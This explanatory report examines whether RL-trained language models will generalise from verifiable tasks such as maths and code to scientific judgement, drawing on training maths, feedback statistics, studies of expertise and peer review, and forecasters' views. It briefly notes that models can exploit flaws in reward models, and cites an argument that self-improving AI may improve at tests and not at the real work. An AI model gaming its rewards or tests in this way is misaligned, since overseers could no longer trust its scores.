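# Whether deep learning generalises to skills with sparse feedback, such as scientific judgement

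## How do AI models learn from feedback, and what is in question?

Nearly all current AI systems are built with deep learning. A deep learning model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Language models, which answer questions and write programs, learn this way first from text and then from scores on their own work. A proof checker or a set of software tests can score a proof or a program within seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a research problem was worth working on, and even then people may disagree.

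AI models have improved fastest at tasks where their work can be scored quickly. It is an open question whether the same methods will also produce skills for which good feedback is rare, late, noisy or costly. Scientific judgement is the main example of such a skill. The answer depends a good deal on how models learn from feedback.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that pretraining tries to make as large as possible:

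$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts. Every token of every text therefore yields a correction. For Olmo 3, an open family of models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 130 times the 45 billion in post-training, the stages that turn the raw model into a usable one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

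Supervised fine-tuning is the next stage. The calculation hardly changes, but the model now trains on a much smaller set of example answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss. The model still gets feedback on each of those tokens, but a person or a stronger model must first have written an answer worth copying.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. For open-ended work the score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The usual recipe, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) sets out, then fits a scoring function $r$ so that the probability of people preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number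 into one between 0 and 1. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Once trained, the reward model can score any answer at all, including ones with no answer key. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the example of explaining opportunity cost to a student, where what matters is clarity and completeness. (Reward models have flaws that a model under training can exploit.)

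Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether the answer is correct. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The verifier extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it runs the code and compares the outputs with known correct ones. Lambert was in the group that coined the term, and recalls that they first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because tests can accept many different correct programs that nobody wrote down in advance.

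*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, describes the trade-off between learning from human preferences and learning from a verifier. Human preferences are noisy and vary from person to person. A verifier's feedback is less noisy, but successes may be rare, and it works only where somebody can check the output objectively.

### One update, worked through

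Whichever way the score comes about, the objective is the same. In the notation of Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, it is

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The prompt $x$ comes from a collection of training prompts $\rho$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers, so $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is an answer the model produced for that prompt. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of that answer. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average score high. Unlike the pretraining objective, this formula contains no correct next token.

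Suppose the model attempts the prime-number question four times. The first and third attempts end in 77. The second forgets the prime 2 and ends in 75, and the fourth counts 1 as a prime and ends in 78. The rewards are (1, 0, 1, 0). A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others in its group by subtracting the mean reward (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (also 0.5). The results, known as advantages, are (1, −1, 1, −1). The update then makes the first and third attempts more likely and the other two less likely:

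$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely, and $\eta$ is a small step size. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and gives the right answer with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, which is 50% at the starting value $\theta=0$. Each of the four attempts then contributes 0.5 to the sum, because with only one weight, making a wrong answer less likely has the same effect as making a right one more likely. With $\eta=0.4$, the weight moves to 0.2 and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 55%.

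Two features of this calculation matter later. First, if all four attempts had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, only about 0.4% of its groups of four will contain a success. Second, each attempt's advantage applies equally to all of its tokens. The second attempt may have added up its seven numbers correctly, but the update discourages that addition along with the mistake. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by playing games without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which moves decided it.

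Toby Ord roughly estimates how much less information models get from reinforcement learning (RL) than from pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token of pretraining text gives the model at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 once the model predicts text well. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit, and it comes only after the whole attempt, which ran to more than 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models of early 2025 and perhaps a million for long software tasks. The reward gives a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it gives about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is expected. Dwarkesh similarly argues in *bits per sample* that, for most of training, a sample in RL holds far less information than a sample in supervised learning.

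Ord notes that these are ceilings on what a model could learn. Partial credit can raise them, and one bit about whether a program works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a hasty forum comment. Still, the density of the signal seems to matter in practice. Thinking Machines cites results from the team behind Qwen, a family of open models. RL raised a model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 55.0% to 67.6%, using 17,920 hours of chip time. Having a stronger model grade every token of the same model's attempts raised the score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. This method needs a stronger model that already has the skill, which is a problem for skills that no model has yet.

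### Generalisation, transfer and scientific judgement

This training would be of little use if models improved only on the questions they had practised. Lambert reports that the gains from RLVR carry over to new questions, and to some domains the models weren't trained on. People disagree about how far the gains extend to new domains, and three terms help to clarify the disagreement.

Generalisation is doing well on cases that were not in the training data. Mao and colleagues argue that a model generalises even when it applies a familiar arithmetic procedure to a new sum after seeing many similar sums. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. For example, before reasoning models existed, researchers found that including more computer code in the pretraining data improved models at logical problems that had nothing to do with code. Transfer can also be negative.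 Ord recalls that when DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, this usually made it harder for the system to learn another.

A case is out of distribution when it differs systematically from the cases a model was trained on. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained robots to pick up and place objects, then tested them with categories of object they had never handled and with starting arm positions outside the training range. A robot that had learned only by imitating real demonstrations did about as well as the others on familiar cases but much worse under both changes. So a good score on familiar cases is, by itself, weak evidence of how well a model will handle unfamiliar ones.

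Scientific judgement is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, promising approaches and trustworthy results before the outcome is known. Many researchers call it "research taste", though not all define it the same way. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact, and uses citations to measure impact. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. Both definitions exclude carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified. "Train this network at three learning rates and plot the errors" is a programming task, and a verifier can check much of the work. It takes judgement to decide that the learning rate is the thing to vary, or that the whole line of work is no longer productive.

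Research judgement is hard to test separately from programming skill, because a researcher with good ideas who programs poorly will have few results to show. Jaffe and Sherburn separate the two by having the model under test choose the experiments and draw the conclusions, while a fixed second agent writes all the code. They compare how much computation the model and a human expert each need to reach the same score. Their test supplies the research problem, so it doesn't measure the choice of problem, the part of research with the slowest feedback. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) identifies the lack of clear signals for both learning and evaluation as the difficulty that all such work shares.

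### Toner's two questions

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, published in spring 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where, beyond maths and coding, a computer can automatically grade answers to hard problems. She also asks how far improvement in automatically graded areas will carry over to everything else.

The first question matters because human grading is expensive. If a person has to check every attempt, the model can make only as many attempts as the developer can pay to have graded, and fewer people are qualified to grade harder tasks. If the check is automatic, the limit is computing power. Toner distinguishes between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that have a definite answer, two categories that people often confuse. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it requires a laboratory. A program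 can immediately check whether a poem meets a list of formal constraints, even though there is no single right poem. RL is therefore better suited to writing the poem than to predicting the reaction. Developers could make more tasks gradable by having a language model do the grading. This will work for some tasks and not others, and Toner thinks the only way to find out which is to try.

On the second question, Toner already saw some spillover. Models trained mostly on maths and code had picked up habits that ought to help with almost any task, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or breaking a problem into parts. But companies publish so little about their training that it can be hard to tell which of the two questions a success bears on. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, was good at something other than maths. OpenAI had trained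 it with RL on browsing tasks, but Toner could not tell whether the company had found a way to grade such tasks at scale or whether a little training on them had been enough because of the earlier training on maths and code.

She guessed that automatic grading would reach a few more areas, a small share of what people want from AI, and that the resulting generalisation would let developers cover a much wider range with small, hand-made sets of examples. She did not know how few examples would be enough. Developers might need one set for "be a personal assistant", or separate sets for booking a flight and scheduling a meeting. A later review, *AI in 2025*, found that the spillover from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one was still unclear after two years of trying. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the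 four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Developers might find a way to score scientific judgement itself, or models' judgement might improve as a by-product of training on tasks that developers can already score.

### Later, lower or never

Suppose a model can prove hard theorems but still chooses worse experiments than an experienced scientist. This would be consistent with at least three claims about the future, which people confuse with one another.

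One claim is that the same methods will produce judgement, but that it will reach any given level later than checkable skills do. Sparse feedback, taken alone, mostly supports this claim. If each unit of computation teaches the model less, the developer needs more computation, and the skill is delayed until that computation is available.

Another possibility is that judgement will level off lower than mathematics, so that more training would keep improving a model's mathematics after it had stopped improving its judgement. Toner suggests this could happen because predicting human text tends to pull a model towards human performance, whereas RL against an automatic check can go far past it, as it did in Go. If models can learn judgement only by imitation, it may settle near the level of the people they imitate. But a model with the judgement of a very good scientist would still be enormously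 useful, even if it were better at mathematics.

The strongest claim is that current methods will never produce the skill, however much data and computation they use. A forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, makes roughly this claim about AGI as a whole. It lists generalisation and data efficiency among six problems that need new fundamental research, and holds that language models have made no progress on any of them. The claim is about current methods, so success with a new kind of training would not refute it. A poor score today is also weak evidence for it, because models with the same score can improve by very different amounts with further training. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints (saved snapshots) of OLMo models that both got 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems and gave them the same RL with correct rewards. One reached 8.5% in its best run, and the other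 reached 55%.

Comparing successive models can distinguish these claims, but testing one model once cannot, because all three imply that judgement currently lags behind checkable skills. If judgement is only delayed, then in newer models it should eventually reach the levels that checkable skills reached earlier. If it has a lower ceiling, its gains should shrink even as training grows and checkable skills keep improving. If the methods cannot produce it, it should stay near its starting level across successive models, apart from any gains that come from knowing more facts and writing better code.

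## Why is scientific judgement hard to give feedback on?

All three claims start from the premise that scientific judgement gets worse feedback than mathematics or programming. How much worse depends on the decision. A researcher may find out overnight whether an experiment was worth running, but never find out whether a different problem would have been a better use of five years.

### Verifier's law

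*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, describes which tasks supply good feedback. For many tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, the effort is about equal. Sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for them would take years.

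Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
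- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem, and not only to sort them into right and wrong.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. This problem has all five properties, since a computer can immediately check that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon.

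As evidence, Wei observes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the previous ten years had the first four properties, and that AI had solved most of the benchmarks people had proposed. He adds that a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because it means people have seldom measured progress on tasks that lack them. The law also covers only tasks that are easy to verify, so it leaves open whether AI will solve the rest by some other route, such as transfer.

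Work done beforehand can also make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does the same for many programs. But producing an answer key for an unsolved research problem would require doing the research.

### Why a check can be hard

People use "hard to verify" for several difficulties. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about testing AI models, separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to check. Mint's *Shield yourself*, a newspaper column, sorts fields by where the answer comes from. Software either works or doesn't. A lender finds out only later whether a borrower will repay a loan. Pluto's status as a planet depends on expert agreement, and 424 astronomers settled it by a vote in 2006. The outcome of a negotiation depends on what the other side will accept.

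The columnist expects AI to cope with delayed feedback but to have much more trouble where the answer is whatever people decide, because that answer doesn't exist until they decide. This seems too strong, since a consensus can be partly predictable before it forms. The column mentions a model that predicted the outcomes of US Supreme Court cases with over 70% accuracy.

Testing a judgement can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but could harm them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but less informative. The author thinks that research on making AI more capable has reasonably safe and direct feedback, because although a research idea is hard to judge in isolation, a good one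 eventually raises benchmark scores. Research on keeping very powerful AI under control may have no such test, because the direct one would be to build the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

Other checks, such as synthesising a chemical or training a large model, are merely expensive. Models will probably learn the tasks that need these checks first, because developers can pay for more of them. Money helps much less when a result takes ten years to arrive, or when people disagree about what makes a problem important.

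### Three research decisions

A doctoral student in machine learning has to choose a problem and experiments, and at some point decide whether to give up on an approach that isn't working.

A scientist's choice of problem does badly on all five of Wei's properties. Researchers disagree about which problems matter. Each result takes years of somebody's work, so feedback is slow and hard to collect at scale. Luck and fashion affect how the field receives the result, which makes the feedback noisy. Citations give a continuous score, but they are only a proxy. Most of the difficulties above also apply at once, since the goal is unclear, the outcome is late and its value depends partly on what other experts come to think. The scientist also never sees what she would have achieved on the problem she turned down.

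The next experiment is a much better case. It may finish overnight, and a developer could run thousands of small ones in parallel, so much of the difficulty is expense. But a good experiment is one that improves later decisions, and this isn't the same as one with a positive result. Decision theorists call the relevant quantity the value of information:

$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(u\mid a,s)\right]-\max_a \mathbb{E}(u\mid a)$$

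Here $s$ is the result of the experiment, $a$ is what the researcher does next and $u$ is how much she gets out of it. The formula compares the best she can expect if she acts after seeing the result with the best she can expect if she acts now. Suppose she can spend the year on a safe project worth 4 points, or on a risky one with a 30% chance of being worth 10 and otherwise worth nothing. The risky project is worth 3 on average, so without more information she takes the safe one. If a week-long pilot study would reveal whether the risky idea works, she has a 30% chance of switching and getting 10, and a 70% chance of staying and getting 4, which averages 5.8. That is 1.8 more than the 4 she would get without the pilot, so the pilot is worth 1.8 points minus the value of the week it takes.

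This excellent pilot ends in a negative result seven times in ten, so a verifier that rewarded positive results would usually penalise it. The verifier would also reward experiments that are certain to work and couldn't change anybody's plans, even though their value of information is zero. Researchers almost never calculate the value of information. Scientific judgement about experiments is largely a learned sense of what the calculation would show.

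It is hard to learn from giving up on a research approach too early, because the mistake is rarely discovered. If a student persists and the approach works, she finds out that she was right to continue, but if she gives up, usually nobody finds out whether another month would have been enough. For short computer experiments, a developer could get this feedback by paying for copies of a model to continue a sample of abandoned projects and counting how many succeed. Doing the same for clinical trials would be far too slow and expensive.

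### What rare, noisy and late feedback costs

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and training compares attempts in batches of 64. The chance that a batch contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{64}\approx 0.0064$$

or about 0.6%. The other batches contain only failures, and with the group-comparison algorithm described earlier they teach the model nothing. On average it takes about 157 batches to get a useful one. That batch then has a strong effect, because the one success gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure about −0.13. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, 47% of batches contain a success. The worst of the problem is getting started, and how bad it is depends on the price of an attempt. A developer can afford 10,000 attempts at a short proof. With year-long research projects, a single success would take 10,000 years of work.

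Partial credit can provide feedback while models still fail at a task. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models, released over about three years, the task of reproducing an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper. In the experiment, two players argue over which digit an image shows by revealing pixels to a judge. Almost no model produced a correct reproduction until OpenAI's GPT-5, but scores against a list of 14 requirements had been improving ever since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a verifier could have found little difference between them. The post concludes that a task can look unverifiable because current models are bad at it. This is a fair warning, but the 14 requirements came from a finished paper. For an open problem, deciding what counts as partial progress already takes scientific judgement.

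Noise has a different cost. Write a good outcome as +1 and a bad one as −1, and suppose that each label is right with probability $p$. The average label on a good project is then $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ instead of 1. If labels are right 60% of the time, that is 0.2, a fifth of the full signal. The random error in an average of $n$ labels shrinks only with $\sqrt{n}$, so making the error five times smaller takes 25 times as many labels:

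$$\frac{n_{\text{noisy}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}\approx\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

The factor is about 1.6 when labels are right 90% of the time, 4 at 75% and 100 at 55%. At 50% the labels carry no information, so no number of them is enough. The formula assumes the errors are independent. If every judge overrates fashionable methods, more labels will just train the model to overrate them too.

Errors in feedback do more damage when successes are rare. If only 100 of a million attempts are real successes, a check that is right 99% of the time will pass 99 of them and about 10,000 failures. Only about 1% of the rewarded attempts are then real successes. A proof checker that almost never passes a false proof is much more useful here than an expert who is right 99% of the time, and no expert is nearly that good at predicting which research will matter.

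Delay limits how often a learner can improve and try again, even though it doesn't make labels less accurate. A developer could run a thousand year-long projects in parallel, but all the results would arrive at the end of the year, so ten rounds of improvement would take ten years.

Long projects also make it hard to work out which decisions deserve the credit, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose that a project's outcome is the sum of the effects of 100 independent, equally important decisions. Each decision then accounts for 1% of the variation in outcomes, so its correlation with the outcome is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. The sampling error of a correlation measured over $n$ projects is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 400 projects before a correlation of 0.1 is twice the error. Real projects are easier to learn from, because results come in along the way and a researcher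 can often work out why something failed.

### How people learn the skill

No scientist completes 400 projects that each take a year, so people with good judgement must have acquired it some other way. Much of it seems to come from other people. *Developing taste*, an essay by a researcher who supervises students, describes an apprenticeship in which the student roughly guesses what the supervisor considers good, produces something to that standard, and brings it back to find out how close the guess was. The supervisor comments on drafts, figures and half-formed plans, so the student gets feedback long before other researchers judge the paper.

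The essay suggests that students might learn faster by judging dozens of examples of other people's work, because producing their own is slow. It cites research in which people learned to judge without first learning to produce, for instance by practising on X-rays until they could spot fractures. Whether a bone is broken has a definite answer, though, whereas the essay admits that a supervisor's idea of good scientific work may not be the right standard. Apprenticeship, like training a model on a stronger model's grades, can pass on judgement efficiently only if the supervisor or stronger model already has it.

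The judgement a supervisor passes on also goes out of date. A sense of which experiments are informative is specific to a field and a period, and researchers who change fields usually need time to learn the new one before their instincts are any good. Suppose a lesson loses half its value every five years. Feedback that takes five years to arrive is then half as useful as immediate feedback. Waiting for long-run outcomes is an even bigger problem in fast-moving fields such as machine learning, where lessons go out of date sooner.

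*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer cues that reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Klein and Kahneman agreed on this even though Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure, and Kahneman had studied the mistakes of confident professionals. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) describes a consensus since the 1990s that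 intuitive expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Scientists meet these conditions for some of their work. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians and astronomers, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. They also argue that most experts are skilled at only part of their job. For example, auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a scientist is probably better at predicting whether an experiment will run properly than which topic will matter in ten years. Kahneman and Klein say that intelligence analysts and others who make long-term judgements get "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their failures, which tends to make them overconfident.

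Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky tested one research decision directly in 1969, by asking experienced methodologists and statisticians how many cases they would use in various experiments. The respondents, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, followed their intuitions and chose badly, without applying rules they certainly knew.

Feedback can also be plentiful and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often felt that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the infection and made his predictions come true. Something similar could happen in science when an eminent researcher calls a topic promising and money, students and citations follow.

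A good track record is also weaker evidence of judgement than it looks. If two researchers each complete 30 projects, and one has a 10% chance of an important result on each project while the other has a 20% chance, the weaker researcher will get at least as many important results about 18% of the time. Both may well attribute their results to good judgement.

### How far experts agree about research

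It is easier to test how scientists judge finished papers than how they choose problems. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two panels review the same papers without telling them about the overlap. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compared the verdicts on 882 papers. The panels disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each panel rejected about half the papers that the other accepted, and a smaller experiment at the 2014 conference had found much the same.

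Many of these papers were borderline, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the rate of disagreement to 16%. But on 24 papers, each panel was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The panels agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common, which is hardly better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

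Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 experiment, which they had run, to find out where the disagreement came from. They split each score into three parts:

$$y_{i,j}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{i,j}$$

The score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ is made up of the quality that all reviewers see in the paper ($f_i$), how generous the reviewer is in general ($b_j$), and their personal opinion of the paper ($\epsilon_{i,j}$). The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. So after correcting for generosity, about half the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

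That sounds bad for anyone who hopes to train a model on expert ratings, but the arithmetic is fairly encouraging. If the scores follow bell curves, as the model assumes, a single reviewer who compares two papers will side with the shared opinion with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{1.28}{1.28+1.27}}\approx0.75$$

If labels are 75% accurate, a developer needs four times as many as if they were all correct, which is affordable. So disagreement between reviewers is not much of an obstacle to learning what they think on average.

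The more serious problem is that reviewers' average opinion may be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence counted the accepted papers' citations seven years later. Across 414 papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so it may well be zero. If the true correlation is 0.051, the higher-scoring of two accepted papers gets more citations about 51.6% of the time. At that rate, a developer who wanted to predict citations would need roughly 950 times as many labels based on review scores as error-free labels.

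This figure probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Nobody had asked the reviewers to predict citations, which are also a flawed measure of scientific value. Among 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced to where they eventually appeared, lower scores did go with fewer citations. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Getting reviewers to agree more would not necessarily improve their choices, since two panels that accepted papers based on the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

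Authors usually know their paper better than its reviewers do, but their judgements were not impressive either. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in 2021 the median author gave their own paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, although the conference accepted only about 26%. When co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

By these tests, experts have a modest ability to judge research. They can filter out weak work but are much less reliable at picking out the best, where good judgement would be most valuable. Matching a typical reviewer is therefore not a very high standard for an AI model, and a model might exceed it by imitation alone. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's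 diagnoses, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same cues consistently. Across 136 comparisons of professional judgement with mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine, the rules did better in 63, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

Kahneman and Klein also list what such a rule needs, including a measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Reviewing conference papers comes fairly close to meeting these requirements, with thousands of similar submissions every year. Choosing a new research problem is much further from meeting them, because a problem worth choosing may have few close precedents.

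## What are the arguments that such skills will lag, and the replies?

Sparse feedback makes scientific judgement slow to learn directly, but models might get it indirectly, for instance as a by-product of learning to prove theorems. An argument that judgement will lag therefore has to cover the indirect routes as well. The people who expect a lag seldom lay out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their writings, it goes like this:

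1. Recent gains in AI have come largely from RL on tasks that a verifier can check.
2. Those gains carry over only partly to other tasks.
3. Developers cannot cheaply make a good training signal for judgement.
4. Pretraining and larger models do not supply judgement by another route.

If all this is true, judgement will lag behind checkable skills. How much each premise has to establish depends on the kind of lag.

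| Premise | Judgement comes later | Judgement levels off lower | Current methods never produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of recent gains | Helps explain the present gap | Not needed | Not needed |
| Partial transfer | Transfer is slow | Transfer runs out early | Transfer never yields the skill |
| No cheap signal | Each lesson costs more | Past some level, no affordable signal is good enough | No signal works at any price |
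| Pretraining and scale | They help slowly | They help up to roughly human level | They never yield the skill |

The claim in the last column is very hard to defend, because a single route that worked would refute it, even if that route took enormous resources. The claim that judgement will come later is much easier to defend, because it holds even if every route works, as long as they are all slow.

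The best-known proponents mostly defend the weaker claims. In a July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Toby Ord separates skills with verifiable rewards from the rest. He can see how RL takes AI past human level at the first group, but says there is "not that much of a theory of the case" for the others. He still thinks AI might gain those skills soon. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) gives his median date for AI that transforms the world as 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a century away.

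Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that fully automating AI research would not quickly lead to superhuman ability in everything else. He thinks an AI improving itself in an isolated data centre would get better at tests without getting much better at the work the tests stand for. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed still expects superhuman ability to come, but more slowly. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects AI to take perhaps another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

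Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is much more optimistic. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% confident of AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of the other 10% is the risk of events such as an invasion of Taiwan. The rest is his doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

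### How far gains on checkable tasks carry over

OpenAI's models fit the premise about recent gains well. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months all its progress came from post-training and more RL. But SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, and Amodei says pretraining still brings gains. The premise may therefore describe progress in 2024 and 2025 better than later progress.

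Ord thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) produce different kinds of progress. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he argues that RL teaches a narrow task in great depth. DeepMind's superhuman Go system, for example, couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that the developer never had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so a better score on one subject used to go with improvement on many others. When OpenAI released GPT-3 and GPT-4, the public found abilities that the company hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on RL.

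He presents this as a hypothesis, and the game-playing systems are imperfect evidence for it because they were never trained on text. A language model already has some knowledge of nearly every subject when RL begins, which may give the new skills more to build on.

Patel's evidence is that AI companies pay for RL environments, which are practice tasks with built-in scoring, to teach models how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He reasons that if models will soon learn on the job, this practice is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. Reed adds the example of Mechanize, which makes such environments. One engineer there spends a week on each, to fix a single failure observed in a leading model.

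One reply is that companies only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn like people. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. He also points out that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, yet companies are paying to teach models to make them.

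Amodei, by contrast, thinks companies buy environments for their variety and don't intend to cover every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting that fiction didn't help much with other texts. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages, and began to show abilities that nobody had specifically trained. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern by roughly fitting a line to it. RL began with competition mathematics, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, so Amodei expects it to generalise in the same way.

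Reed finds the analogy weak, and thinks companies would have given a better demonstration by now if RL generalised broadly. A reader of his essay objected that generalisation can arrive abruptly, as in grokking, where a network that has long since memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right. So the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence for Reed's view. Companies' spending on a wide range of environments is hardly evidence at all, because they would buy them whether they expected poor generalisation or were trying to bring about good generalisation.

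Amodei also says that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks it can verify to tasks it can't. In his pessimistic scenario, models learn to do everything that can be checked, and many of the gains carry over to tasks that can't be, but models don't fully master those tasks. Judgement would then improve a good deal before levelling off. Direct measurements of transfer are better evidence than either side's analogies.

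### The price of a training signal

Anyone can eventually check whether a cafe makes a profit, so profit could serve as a reward for RL. Ord objects that an RL system might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafes before it learned to run a good one, which would be impractical.

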